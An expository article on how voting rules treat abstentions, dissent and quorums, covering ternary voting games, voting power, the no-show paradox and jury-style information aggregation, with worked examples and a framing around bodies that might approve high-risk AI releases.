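# How voting rules count abstentions and dissent, and whether they suit the approval of high-risk AI

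## What an abstention does under different counting rules

A voting rule, or decision rule, is the procedure by which a group turns its members' votes into a single decision. In the simplest case, members vote yes or no on one proposal, and the rule sets how many yes votes the proposal needs to pass. Most committees, parliaments and international councils also let members abstain, which means taking part in the vote without choosing either side. Groups differ in how they count abstentions, and the difference can decide whether a proposal passes.

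The counting rule matters most when members want to disagree without stopping the group. A delegate may have doubts about a proposal and want them on the record, but still prefer adoption to another year of delay. The counting rule determines whether the delegate can do this by abstaining. Members of any body in which companies, independent evaluators or governments jointly approved the release of a high-risk AI system, one whose failure or misuse could do serious harm, would face the same problem. They would need some way to object and would need to know beforehand how an objection affects the result.

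Meir points out in *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice* that most research on collective choice tacitly assumes that everyone affected votes, although abstention and partial participation are normal.

### The vocabulary of a vote

When a proposal fails, the status quo continues, so the old law or last year's budget stays in force, or the product stays off the market. Dissent means recorded disagreement with a proposal, whether or not it helps to defeat the proposal. A no vote is dissent, and an abstention can be too, as when a member disapproves but finds a no vote politically risky. Members also abstain because they are undecided, feel badly informed, or have a conflict of interest that obliges them to stay out. The tally doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

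An abstaining member counts toward any minimum attendance, but an absent member does not. Writers on elections often use "abstention" to include citizens who stay at home, which blurs a difference that matters under several rules. A blank vote is a third case, in which the voter hands in a ballot with no choice marked. Under some laws, blank ballots are discarded, and under others they are included in the total. If a proposal needs more than half of a total that includes them, every blank ballot makes it harder to pass.

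A simple majority means more yes votes than no votes, with abstentions ignored. An absolute majority means yes votes from more than half of all members, so an abstention works as a no. *Abstentions in the German Bundesrat and Ternary Decision Rules* (Käufl, Pukelsheim and Ruff, 2010) notes that people use the phrase "straight majority" for both. An intermediate rule requires yes votes from more than half of the members present, so abstaining counts against the proposal but staying away does not. If 24 members of a 30-member body attend and 20 of them vote yes or no, the proposal needs 11 yes votes under a simple majority, 13 under the intermediate rule, and 16 under an absolute majority.

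A supermajority is any threshold above one half, most often two thirds. Here too, the result can depend on what the fraction is taken of. A smaller difference is that some bodies require two thirds or more, while others require strictly more than two thirds.

Under the strict unanimity rule, members vote yes or no, and a single no defeats the proposal. Every member therefore has a veto, the power to defeat a proposal alone. Other rules reserve the veto for a few members or, as in majority with veto, let every member cast it as a third option besides yes and an ordinary no.

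Bodies that require unanimity but allow abstentions have to decide whether an abstention blocks a decision. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states vote, treats an abstention as a yes when a decision requires unanimity and mostly as a no otherwise, a practice Käufl and colleagues call peculiar. In the UN Security Council, a permanent member can also abstain without blocking a resolution.

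An approval quorum is a minimum number of yes votes. An absolute majority is an approval quorum set just above half the membership. A participation quorum is a minimum number of members taking part, however they vote, and it can give opponents a reason to leave rather than vote no. Suppose a body of 15 decides by simple majority but needs ten participants. Seven members vote yes, three vote no and five stay away, so the proposal passes. If one of the three opponents had walked out, only nine members would have taken part and the vote would have been void. If the five absent members had come and abstained, they would have counted toward the quorum, and the walkout would not have blocked the proposal.

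### One formula for the majority rules

Let *Y*, *N* and *A* stand for the numbers of yes votes, no votes and abstentions. Let *w*, the abstention weight, stand for how much an abstention counts against the proposal. The proposal passes if

*Y* > *N* + *wA*.

With *w* = 0, abstentions have no effect and the formula gives a simple majority. With *w* = 1, yes votes must outnumber no votes and abstentions combined, which is an absolute majority when every member takes part. If the rule requires a majority of the whole membership, *A* must also include absent members. With *w* = −1, each abstention counts as a yes vote. *w* can also be a fraction. For example, at *w* = 1/2, two abstentions count as one no vote.

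The inequality is strict, so a tie leaves the status quo in place. Real rules often favor the status quo. Zwicker (2009), in *Anonymous Voting Rules with Abstention*, treats a built-in bias against passing motions as a normal feature of legislative voting and does not assume that approval and rejection are symmetric.

The margin is *Y* − *N* − *wA*, and the proposal passes when it is above zero. If one member moves from yes to abstention, *Y* falls by 1 and *A* rises by 1, so the margin drops by 1 + *w*. If a member moves from abstention to no, the extra no subtracts 1 and removing the abstention adds back *w*, so the margin drops by 1 − *w*.

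Add the two drops and *w* cancels:

(1 + *w*) + (1 − *w*) = 2.

Changing a vote from yes to no counts 2 against the proposal under every rule. The choice of *w* only determines how that 2 is split between the move from yes to abstention and the move from abstention to no. A body that reduces the effect of one move therefore increases the effect of the other, so no value of *w* makes both harmless.

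Käufl and colleagues impose two conditions on any rule with three kinds of vote, and these limit the sensible values of *w*. The first is that a winning proposal must still win when a member moves closer to yes, which confines *w* to the range from −1 to 1. Above 1, an abstainer who switched to no would raise the margin, and below −1, a supporter could help the proposal by abstaining. The second is that a proposal without a single yes vote must fail, which every negative *w* violates. If 15 members all abstain at *w* = −1, the proposal passes because its zero yes votes exceed the −15 on the right-hand side of the formula. Felsenthal and Machover, two theorists of voting power, had asked only that a proposal fail when everyone votes no, which would allow this result. Käufl and colleagues reject that as impractically generous.

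A simple majority passes both tests, but a proposal could still pass with one yes vote and 14 abstentions. A body that finds this unacceptable can add an approval quorum. A participation quorum would not prevent this, because abstainers count as taking part.

"Abstention-weighted" is a convenient description of these rules, but it does not appear to be an established term. It can also confuse readers, because "weighted voting" usually refers to members who hold unequal numbers of votes, as shareholders do. Käufl and colleagues instead write of "ternary" rules, Zwicker writes of a "middle option", and Freixas and Zwicker (2003) name the wider family in their title, *Weighted voting, abstention, and multiple levels of approval*.

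### A committee of fifteen

Suppose that in a committee of 15, 7 members vote for a proposal, 3 vote against it and 5 abstain. If each abstention counts as *w* votes against, the margin is 7 − 3 − 5*w*, or 4 − 5*w*, so the proposal passes when *w* is below 4/5.

| *w* | How the rule treats an abstention | Cost of moving from yes to abstention | Cost of moving from abstention to no | Margin | Result |
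|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | as a yes | 0 | 2 | 9 | passes |
| 0 | ignores it (simple majority) | 1 | 1 | 4 | passes |
| 1/2 | as half a no | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | passes |
| 1 | as a no (absolute majority) | 2 | 0 | −1 | fails |

The proposal also fails if the committee requires nine yes votes, since it has only seven, and it fails under unanimity because three members voted no. Under a two-thirds requirement, it passes if the threshold applies to votes cast, since seven of ten is 70 percent, but fails if it applies to all members, since seven of fifteen is less than half.

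A unanimity rule that disregards abstentions can be easier to meet than an absolute majority. If the three opponents abstain instead, the committee has 7 yes votes and 8 abstentions. The proposal now passes under that unanimity rule but still fails under an absolute majority rule.

The values in the table also show how many changed votes it would take to reverse each result. At *w* = 1/2 the proposal has a margin of 1.5. If one supporter abstains instead, the margin falls to zero and the proposal is defeated, whereas it would take three abstainers switching to no to have the same effect. At *w* = 0 the fourth change of either kind defeats the proposal. At *w* = −1 no number of supporters can defeat it by abstaining, and all five abstainers would have to vote no. Under an absolute majority the proposal has already lost, but it would pass if a single abstainer voted yes, since that change adds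 2 to the margin.

In February 2007, the Italian government put a motion to the Senate and received 158 votes in favour, 136 against and 24 abstentions. The Senate at that time treated abstentions as no votes, so the margin was 158 − 136 − 24, or −2, and the government fell. Under a simple majority of yes over no votes, the motion would have passed by 22. Two of the government's own supporters had abstained. If they had voted yes, each would have added 2 to the margin, making it +2. In 2017 the Senate changed its rules so that a measure needs only more yes votes than no votes.

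### A constitution adopted by people who did not vote

Governments have used *w* = −1 in real votes. In 1802 the Helvetic Republic, the centralised state that France had imposed on Switzerland four years earlier, held a referendum on a new constitution. The official result was 239,625 in favour and 92,423 against. The total equals the number of registered voters, 332,048, because the authorities counted everyone who did not vote as a yes. Käufl and colleagues report that opponents outnumbered supporters among those who did vote. Fewer than 92,423 people must therefore have voted yes, and more than 147,000 of the official yes votes must have been abstentions. The constitution would have failed under a simple majority rule, and by a wider margin under an absolute majority rule.

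Modern lists of referendums date the vote to 25 May 1802, but it evidently ran into June. Tillier's *Histoire de la République Helvétique* cites a circular of 8 June in which the bishop's commissioner in Lucerne told the clergy not to oppose the people's vote and threatened to suspend priests who stirred up unfounded fears. Monnier and Kölz's *Bonaparte et la Suisse* (2002) also dates the new constitution to June.

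The authorities counted people who had not voted at all as supporters. Their silence is weaker evidence of consent than that of members who come to a meeting and decline to choose. Some of them may have agreed, but others may not have cared, or may have thought it unwise to object with a French army in the country. Monnier and Kölz record that an armed revolt against the centralised republic broke out in August, as soon as the last French soldiers had crossed the border. The revolt does not show how the non-voters felt, but it is hard to reconcile with the official result of 72 percent approval.

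The Batavian Republic, a Dutch state under French influence, had already counted non-voters as supporters of its own constitution in 1801. Lucerne did the same in 1848, when the Swiss cantons voted on the constitution of the modern federal state. According to Rielle (2010), in *Die Gründung des schweizerischen Bundesstaates 1848*, the canton's liberal government added the 30 percent of citizens who had stayed away to the yes votes.

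Rielle's account of 1848 also shows a problem with the threshold. The Diet, the assembly of cantonal envoys, had to decide whether the cantons had accepted the constitution, but the draft didn't say how many had to agree. The treaty of 1815 would have required all of them, and only fifteen and a half had accepted. The liberal majority in the Diet settled for an undefined "sufficient majority" and declared the constitution adopted. Members can plan their objections if they know in advance that silence means yes, or that fifteen cantons are enough, but not if the proposal's supporters choose the rule after the votes are in.

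### Changing the result and being heard

A dissenter may want to change the outcome or to let others know they disagree, and a vote can do one without the other.

For a member who wants to change the outcome, only the margin matters. Under an absolute majority, an abstention hurts a proposal as much as a no vote, so such a member has no reason to prefer voting no. An opponent can therefore help defeat a proposal without being recorded in the minutes as voting against it. With *w* = −1, an abstention helps the proposal's supporters, so an opponent has to vote no.

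Whether an abstention conveys a member's view depends on what the group records and who reads the record. In the German Bundesrat, the chamber where the state governments vote, the minutes record which states abstained, but the presiding officer counts only the yes votes. Abstaining there therefore has the same effect on the result as voting no, but sends a milder message.

Even an accurate record of an abstention may not show what the member meant by it, because people abstain for many reasons. The United States Senate deals with this by requiring a senator who abstains to give a reason. In the British House of Commons, a member can vote both yes and no. The two votes cancel out, but they show that the member was present and chose not to take a side.

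The hardest case is a member who wants to put a doubt on record without changing the outcome. Suppose this member would otherwise vote yes. Abstaining reduces the proposal's margin by 1 + *w*, which is zero only when *w* = −1. But at that weight an abstention counts as a yes vote, so a body can approve something that hardly anyone was willing to endorse. At any higher weight, abstaining carries some risk, and how much depends on the other members. In the committee of fifteen, under a simple majority, one doubtful supporter can abstain safely because the proposal has a margin of 4. But if four of the seven supporters have the same doubt and all abstain, each relying on that margin, the vote is three to three and the proposal fails, although all four wanted it to pass.

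## Formal theory of rules with three kinds of vote

Whether a doubtful member's abstention will defeat a proposal depends on the other votes, which the member usually can't foresee. To estimate the likelihood, theorists of voting power list every way the others could vote and count the cases in which one member's choice changes the result. For decades, most of them allowed only two kinds of vote, yes and no.

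### From two options to three

The standard two-option model, the simple game, goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. It lists the groups whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal. As Zwicker points out, the model treats every vote other than yes as a no, so it can represent an absolute majority but not a simple one. Under simple majority in a committee of 15, seven yes votes win against three no votes and lose against eight, but the model gives the same result in both cases if the same seven members vote yes.

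According to Zwicker, Peter Fishburn's *The Theory of Social Choice* (1973) was apparently the first work to take abstention seriously. Fishburn's rules treated approval and disapproval symmetrically. Felsenthal and Machover introduced the ternary voting game in 1997, and Lindner's *Voting Games with Abstention* (2005) restates it for decisions that either pass or fail. Each member chooses 1 (yes), 0 (abstention) or −1 (no), and the game assigns a result to every possible combination of votes. There are 27 combinations with three members and more than 14 million with fifteen.

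A ternary game has to meet three conditions. A proposal passes if everyone votes yes, and it fails if everyone votes no. The third condition, monotonicity, is that a winning proposal still wins if a member's vote moves closer to yes. This condition kept the abstention weight *w* between −1 and 1.

Freixas and Zwicker generalized the model in 2003 to any number of ordered levels of approval, so a body could place "yes with reservations" between yes and abstention. In their weighted version, each member has a separate weight for each level, and a proposal passes if the weights for the levels members choose add up to at least a quota.

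*Power in voting rules with abstention* (Freixas and Lucchetti, 2014) gives an example with three members and a quota of 1. Members *a* and *b* each add 1 by voting yes and nothing otherwise. Member *c* adds nothing by voting yes or abstaining, and subtracts 2 by voting no. The proposal passes if *a* or *b* votes yes and *c* does not vote no. If *a* and *b* were sponsors and *c* an inspector, the inspector could abstain without affecting the result, but could also block the proposal by voting no.

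No single value of *w* does this well, because the only value that makes abstention harmless, −1, also lets a proposal pass without a yes vote. Here only *c*'s abstention is harmless, and the proposal still needs a sponsor's yes. The drawback is that a yes from *c* helps the proposal no more than an abstention does. *The influence relation for ternary voting games* (Parker, 2012) proves more generally that a third option permits unequal distributions of power that no simple game can produce.

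### Pivotal votes in a committee of three

A member is pivotal if the proposal would pass with their yes and fail with their no, given how everyone else voted. A member's voting power is the probability of being pivotal. Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965 independently proposed this measure for votes with two options. Felsenthal and Machover extended it to three by assuming that the other members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes, abstain or vote no.

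With two other members, that gives nine equally likely cases. The table lists the votes by the third member that let the proposal pass.

| The other two members | Cases | Simple majority | Absolute majority | Abstention counted as yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 1 | any vote | any vote | any vote |
| One yes, one abstention | 2 | yes or abstention | yes only | any vote |
| One yes, one no | 2 | yes only | yes only | yes or abstention |
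| Both abstain | 1 | yes only | none | any vote |
| One abstention, one no | 2 | none | none | yes or abstention |
| Both no | 1 | none | none | none |
| **Pivotal from yes to abstention** | | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0 |
| **Pivotal from abstention to no** | | 2 of 9 | 0 | 4 of 9 |
| **Pivotal from yes to no** | | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

A member's power to change the outcome by switching from yes to no is the same under an absolute majority as under a rule that counts abstentions as yes votes. The rules differ when a doubtful supporter abstains instead of voting yes. Abstaining then defeats the proposal in four cases out of nine under an absolute majority, but never under the other rule. Freixas and Lucchetti therefore argue that voting power should be a pair of numbers, one for the step from yes to abstention and one for the step from abstention to no. They compare it to a cholesterol test,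 in which separate LDL and HDL readings are more useful than the total.

A fractional *w* creates no new rule in a committee this small. The results match those of a simple majority when 0 ≤ *w* < 1/2 and those of an absolute majority when 1/2 ≤ *w* ≤ 1.

The assumption that a third of votes are abstentions is harder to defend. Machover, in *Response to Braham and Steffen*, concedes that the value "seems unrealistically high" and is justified only by mathematical simplicity. Lindner instead lets each member abstain with probability *t* and splits the remaining probability equally between yes and no. In the committee of three, the probability of being pivotal is then (1 + *t*²)/2 under a simple majority and (1 − *t*²)/2 under an absolute majority. At *t* = 1/3 these equal the 5/9 and 4/9 in the table. At *t* = 1/10 they are 50.5 and 49.5 percent, so the two rules hardly differ in total power.

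The probabilities for the two steps change more. At *t* = 1/10, under a simple majority, moving from yes to abstention is pivotal 41.5 percent of the time, and moving from abstention to no only 9 percent. If the other two members never abstain, an abstention has the same effect as a no. The third member's vote then matters only when the other two disagree, and in that case an abstention leaves a tie, which defeats the proposal just as a no would.

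Adding a fourth member reverses this. The other three can't tie if they all vote yes or no. If they split two to one in favor, the proposal passes if the fourth member abstains but fails if the fourth member votes no. If they split two to one against, it fails even if the fourth member votes yes. Under a simple majority, whether abstaining is safe can therefore depend on whether the committee has an odd or even number of members, which few people drafting rules of procedure are likely to have considered.

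### Rules that scholars misdescribed

The choice of model has affected how scholars describe real institutions. According to Freixas and Lucchetti, scholars using simple games estimated that a permanent member of the UN Security Council has about ten times the power of a non-permanent member. The simple-game model treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto, which it isn't in practice. Felsenthal and Machover modeled abstention as a separate option and found a ratio of about two to one.

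Freixas and Lucchetti then split the figures by step. If every member votes at random, a permanent member's move from yes to abstention is pivotal in 1.46 percent of cases and its move from abstention to no in 0.80 percent. For a non-permanent member the figures are 1.11 percent and zero. The figures for the first step differ, even though each yes counts equally toward the required nine, because any of five permanent members can veto a proposal that a non-permanent member supports, while only four others can veto one that a permanent member supports.

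In *Models and reality*, Felsenthal and Machover (2002) accused scholars of voting power of misrepresenting the rules of both the Security Council and the US legislature as if abstention were not a distinct option. They suggested that theory had influenced how these scholars read the rules. Someone who works with a two-option model may overlook the third option in the actual rules.

Felsenthal and Machover had tested this idea in *Misreporting rules* (2001) by checking introductory textbooks on American government and international relations, where the two-option model should have had no influence. The textbooks made the same mistake. This is further evidence that misreporting was widespread, but it does not support the proposed explanation, and they called the test inconclusive. They also rejected the excuse that abstentions in these bodies were too rare or unimportant to mention.

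### Choosing an option or choosing to take part

Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen objected to the ternary model, as Steffen (2002) explains in *Essays in the Theory of Voting Power*. A simple majority counts only yes and no votes, so an abstainer has in effect left the assembly. Steffen cites British and German insolvency law, which counts only creditors who vote yes or no toward the majority for a rescue plan. On this view, members first decide whether to take part and only then choose a side. The decision rule becomes a collection of two-option games, one for each group of members who might take part.

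Steffen also draws on the political theorist Peter Morriss, who held that people who abstain show no interest in the outcome and so exercise no power. This fits a shareholder who throws away the ballot, but not a member who attends, follows the debate and concludes that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Machover replies by citing Jeremy Bentham, who condemned staying away but defended abstention by a member equally afraid of error on either side. Bentham wrote that demanding a yes or no from such a person obliges him to lie. He wanted a third list for "neuters" beside the ayes and noes, partly because an assembly that saw many neuter votes would know it had not deliberated enough.

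Machover considers both models legitimate, one for active abstention and the other for abstention by default. Lindner shows that they give the same probabilities for the same *t*, whichever decision comes first. They differ in their default value of *t*. Treating the three options equally gives *t* = 1/3, while treating participation and abstention equally gives *t* = 1/2, which Machover considers perhaps even less realistic than 1/3.

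The value of *t* affects absolute power much more than relative power. Lindner calculated both for the US Electoral College, treating each state's electors as a single voter that could abstain. The largest state was pivotal in 45.8 percent of cases at *t* = 1/3 and 52.1 percent at *t* = 1/2, but its share of all the states' power fell only from 8.7 to 8.6 percent. A doubtful member needs to know their absolute power, which depends on a guess about how often colleagues abstain.

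### Axioms for simple and absolute majority

Axioms can be used to compare voting rules without estimating how people will vote. The best-known result is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem. According to *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2004), it shows that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies four appealing conditions. The rule must give a result for every combination of votes, count all members equally (anonymity), and treat both options equally (neutrality). Also, if the options are tied and one member moves toward one of them, that option must win (positive responsiveness).

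Absolute majority fails the last condition. Suppose that, of 101 people choosing between two options, 30 support each and 41 abstain. If one abstainer instead supports one option, the count becomes 31 to 30, but neither option has the required 51 votes.

In *The forgotten decision rules*, Llamazares (2005) identifies the difference through another axiom, cancellation. If one member votes yes and another no, replacing both votes with abstentions must leave the result unchanged. Absolute majority violates this axiom. With 101 voters, an option wins by 51 to 50 but not by 50 to 0 with 51 abstentions, which Llamazares calls paradoxical for a rule meant to secure wide support.

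Llamazares proves that simple majority is the only rule that satisfies cancellation, neutrality and the strong Pareto principle, by which an option wins if it has some support and no opposition. By cancellation, opposing votes can be removed in pairs until at most one side has any left. If one side has votes left, it wins by the Pareto principle, and if neither does, neutrality requires a tie.

The formula with *w* leads to a similar conclusion. Canceling a pair adds two abstentions without changing *Y* − *N*, so the margin falls by 2*w* unless *w* = 0.

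Whether a body should want cancellation is less clear. Under the axiom, a vote of eight yes to seven no in a committee of 15 is equivalent to one yes and fourteen abstentions. Someone who thinks eight endorsements justify a decision better than one will reject both the axiom and simple majority. Dougherty and Edward (2010), in *The Properties of Simple Vs. Absolute Majority Rule*, observed that scholars had paid little attention to how simple and absolute majority rule differ, though both are common.

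Llamazares prefers a compromise in which an option wins only if it leads by more than a fixed number of votes. With 101 voters and a required lead of more than 25, an option can win by 26 to 0 or 27 to 1, and at least 26 people must change sides before the other option wins. Approvals lack this stability. Llamazares's model allows a result in which neither option wins, but for an approval body that result means refusal, so a proposal that leads by 26 to 0 fails if one supporter abstains instead. Because a result with no winner counts as refusal, an approval rule also can't be fully neutral between approval and refusal.

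### When staying away is stronger than voting no

Ternary games have no separate option for absent members. In *Majorities with a quorum*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2010) add staying at home as a fourth option and distinguish four kinds of majority. The results below are for a body of 100 in which 40 members vote yes, 20 vote no, 25 abstain and 15 stay at home.

| Yes votes must exceed half of | Abstention | Absence | Result | In use |
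|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes and no votes (simple majority) | ignored | ignored | passes, 40 of 60 | Swedish parliament |
| members present | as a no | ignored | fails, 40 of 85 | Finnish parliament |
| members who don't abstain | ignored | as a no | passes, 40 of 75 | no known case |
| all members (absolute majority) | as a no | as a no | fails, 40 of 100 | Spanish Congress, for organic laws |

Under all four rules, an opponent never does better by staying away than by voting no. A participation quorum changes this, as the walkout in the body of 15 showed, and it can even make a no vote help the proposal. In Laruelle and Valenciano's account, the Austrian parliament doesn't allow abstention, and a proposal passes if more than half of the members vote and the yes votes outnumber the no votes. Suppose a body of 100 members uses this rule, and 40 vote yes, 10 vote no and 50 stay away. The proposal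 fails because only 50 members have voted, one short of the quorum.

If an absent opponent now comes in and votes no, the extra vote brings turnout to 51 members and the proposal passes. Opponents would then need 40 no votes to defeat it.

Theorists call this the no-show paradox. *Participation Incentives in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Bullinger, Dong and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a situation in which voters prefer the result they get by abstaining to the result they get by voting. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that it affects a large class of rules for choosing among several candidates. In a vote on a single proposal, a participation quorum is enough to cause it. A rule with such a quorum doesn't fit Freixas and Zwicker's ordered levels, because a no vote is sometimes worse for the proposal than staying at home and sometimes better.

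The exact wording of the quorum determines which tactic works. Until 1890 the US Congress required a minimum number of yes and no votes together, so an opponent could help prevent a quorum while sitting in the chamber by not voting. An approval quorum removes this problem because it counts only yes votes, so leaving has the same effect on the quorum as voting no. Laruelle and Valenciano favor the third rule in the table, the majority of members who don't abstain. It has an implicit participation requirement, but opponents never do better by staying away than by voting no.

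The same incentive exists in referendums. Citing work by Pedro Côrte-Real and Paulo Pereira, Laruelle and Valenciano note that Germany and Hungary avoid it by using approval quorums. The theory shows that a participation quorum can reward a boycott, but not how many citizens respond. Low turnout alone can't settle that, because it doesn't distinguish opponents who stay home on purpose from people who don't care. Opponents in a small approval body can exploit the paradox more easily, since a few of them can count who is present and agree to leave.

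### Beliefs, motives and audiences

Voting-power measures ignore what members want, and critics object to this. Steffen replies that the omission is deliberate, because a constitution should outlast its first members. Their preferences and alliances will change, so Steffen argues that designers should judge the rules without considering either. The argument is weaker when a preference depends on the seat rather than the person who holds it. For example, an applicant with a vote on its own application will nearly always vote yes, whoever represents it.

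The numbers also depend on the assumption that members vote independently. If two members of the committee of three always vote alike, and are equally likely to choose each option, the third member is pivotal under a simple majority only when the other two abstain. This makes the third member pivotal in one case in three, compared with five in nine under independent voting. Under an absolute majority, the third member is never pivotal if the other two always vote alike.

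Members who have studied the same proposal will often agree because they have seen the same evidence. In the nine-case count, a colleague's no vote is one of three equally likely events. But in a real committee, the vote may reflect a failed test that the other members haven't seen, and a member who knew of that test might no longer want the proposal to pass.

A pivot count also leaves out people outside the voting body. Bentham thought this outside audience was the main reason to record neuter votes. Under a simple majority, staying away and casting a neuter vote have the same effect on the result. But he argued that a member who stays away can make excuses, while a neuter vote "subjects the individual who gives it to the judgment of public opinion".

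## The theory of voting to pool information

Members often vote without knowing what evidence their colleagues have seen, so economists and political scientists also study voting as a way to combine what each member knows. They ask which rule brings the group closest to the decision its members would make if they had seen all the evidence.

These models have two kinds of members. Common-value members all want to approve good proposals and refuse bad ones, but they hold different evidence about the proposal. Private-value members oppose the proposal whatever the facts, perhaps because it would hurt their business. The group can make a wrong approval, by passing a bad proposal, or a wrong refusal, by rejecting a good one.

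The Marquis de Condorcet published the founding result in 1785. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and members vote independently on their own evidence, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Condorcet assumed that members vote honestly. In 1996, David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that doing so can be against a member's interest even when everyone wants the same outcome.

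### Nine members with one test each

Suppose nine common-value members consider a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each privately runs a test that is right 70 percent of the time, whether the proposal is good or bad. The tests err independently. The members think a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong refusal, and they don't talk before voting.

If all nine members vote according to their own test results under majority rule, the group errs 9.9 percent of the time, which is the chance that five or more of the nine tests are wrong. No rule can do better with this evidence. Members also have no reason to vote differently, because a member's vote decides the outcome only when the other eight split four to four. Those eight results then cancel out, leaving the member's own test as the only evidence to vote on.

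### Why unanimity makes members vote against their evidence

Under unanimity, a member's vote is pivotal only if all eight others vote yes, because a single no defeats the proposal. If the others vote honestly, those eight yes votes mean eight positive tests. Each positive test multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by 7/3, and each negative test divides them by the same amount. A member whose own test was negative should therefore still vote yes, because eight positives and one negative give odds of (7/3)⁷, or about 377 to 1, that the proposal is good.

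But if every member with a negative result did this, everyone would always vote yes, and the eight yes votes would reveal nothing. The member's own negative test would then be a good reason to vote no. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked out where these two pressures balance. Members with positive evidence vote yes. Members with negative evidence vote yes with a probability *x* that makes them indifferent between yes and no. For nine members, the condition is

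0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3*x*)⁸ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7*x*)⁸.

The left side is the probability, after a negative test, that the proposal is good and all eight others vote yes. The right side is the same probability for a bad proposal. The solution is *x* = 0.77, so a member with negative evidence still votes yes about 77 percent of the time. Each colleague's yes then multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by only 1.11. Eight yes votes together multiply the odds by 7/3, which exactly offsets the member's own negative test. The result can describe a real committee in which no one votes at random, as long as about three in four members with negative evidence go along with the others.

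At this balance, each member votes yes to a good proposal with probability 0.93 and to a bad one with probability 0.84. The probability that all nine vote yes is 0.52 for a good proposal and 0.20 for a bad one, so the group refuses 48 percent of good proposals and approves 20 percent of bad ones. The average error is 34 percent, more than three times the error under majority rule.

The doubters have a sensible reason to go along with the others. If everyone voted honestly under unanimity, only one bad proposal in 50,000 would pass, but 96 percent of good ones would fail, and the average error would be 48 percent. Going along lowers the average error but gives up most of the protection against bad proposals that unanimity is supposed to provide. Feddersen and Pesendorfer were writing about criminal juries, where a yes is a vote to convict and a wrong approval is the conviction of an innocent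 person. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) cite the folk wisdom that unanimous verdicts protect the innocent, and add that this seems correct if jurors vote sincerely.

Adding members doesn't help. The table shows the same calculation for groups of different sizes, again with tests that are right 70 percent of the time.

| Members | Wrong refusals under unanimity | Wrong approvals under unanimity | Errors of each kind under majority rule |
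|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 14% | 22% |
| 9 | 48% | 20% | 10% |
| Very many | 47% | 23% | near 0 |

Under unanimity, each doubter becomes more willing to vote yes as the group grows, and wrong approvals become more common. Under any rule that requires a fixed fraction of yes votes below 100%, the rates of wrong approval and wrong rejection both shrink toward zero as the group grows. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found laboratory support for the prediction about individual behavior. Many of their subjects under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence.

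### Abstaining for lack of evidence

Feddersen and Pesendorfer had used the same reasoning in 1996 to explain why people with little information abstain even when voting is no burden. They called the problem the swing voter's curse. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the name is a pun on the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

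Suppose a committee of three decides by simple majority, and a tie defeats the proposal. Member *a* knows whether the proposal is good. Members *b* and *c* have no evidence, though *b* thinks it is 60 percent likely to be bad. If *c* abstains, a no vote from *b* changes the result only when *a* votes yes, which happens only when the proposal is good. Voting no can therefore only do harm, even though *b* thinks the proposal is probably bad. A yes vote from *b* never changes the result, because the proposal passes without it if *a* votes yes and fails on a tie if *a* votes no. If *b* and *c* both abstain, *a* decides alone and is always right.

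A member who abstains for this reason has no objection to record and is deferring to people who know more. Deferring this way works only if the rule ignores abstentions. Under an absolute majority, two abstentions would defeat every good proposal, because *a* can provide only one of the two yes votes required. If abstentions counted as yes votes, the same two abstentions would pass every bad proposal. Since the tally doesn't show why a member abstained, a body that wants to learn about failed tests needs to give members another way to report them.

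### A no that does not block

In the 1998 model, a member with negative evidence can report it only by defeating the proposal. *Get Rid of Unanimity*, a 2014 working paper by Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, proposed a rule called majority with veto, which lets members report such evidence without vetoing the proposal. Members vote yes, no or veto, and the proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes. The revised version, *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (2016), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018, replaces the majority with any approval quorum *k*, so the proposal needs at least *k* yes votes and no veto.

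Suppose there are nine members, as before, with a quorum of five. A member's choice between yes and no affects the result only if exactly four others vote yes and nobody vetoes. If the others vote honestly, their tests are then four positive and four negative, as under majority rule, so the member should vote honestly too. A veto would be a mistake, because it changes the result only if at least five of the other eight vote yes. Even if the others have five positive tests and three negative, and the member's own test is negative, the total is five to four and the proposal is still more likely to be good than bad. The group errs 9.9 percent of the time instead of 34 percent, although every member still has a veto.

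Private-value members veto under this rule and vote no under unanimity, so the proposal fails either way. Common-value members' votes matter only when no private-value member is present, so they can vote as if there were none.

The drawback of this protection, under either rule, is that a single private-value member makes the group refuse even the best proposal. If each of nine members independently has a 10 percent chance of being a private-value member, there is a 61 percent chance that the group has at least one. Bouton and colleagues count refusal as the right decision in that case, because they want a group to adopt a reform only if it leaves no member worse off. A body whose members are states protecting their sovereignty might agree, but one where a member can use the veto to keep a competitor's product off the market might not.

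The model also changes how to judge the doubtful supporters in the committee of fifteen, four of whom abstained under a simple majority and defeated a proposal they all wanted to pass. If they share a single worry that none of them considers serious, that result is a mistake. But if each has a separate piece of negative evidence, the four pieces together may be a good reason to refuse. A common-value member wants a no vote to count if enough others have also found something wrong, not to be harmless in every case.

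### Why abstention needs a quorum

Majority with veto is equivalent to a unanimity rule that allows abstention and adds an approval quorum. If a no vote is relabelled an abstention and a veto is relabelled a no, the proposal passes when nobody votes no and at least *k* members vote yes. The EU's constructive abstention has the same structure, since too many formal abstentions defeat a proposal that nobody opposes.

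Without the quorum, a single no defeats the proposal and nothing else can, so replacing a yes with an abstention never changes the result. A member with negative evidence can still only stop the proposal or let it through. Bouton and colleagues note that people often call this procedure consensus, and that it is strategically equivalent to unanimity. Members may still want to abstain to put their doubts on record, but their abstentions can't affect the decision.

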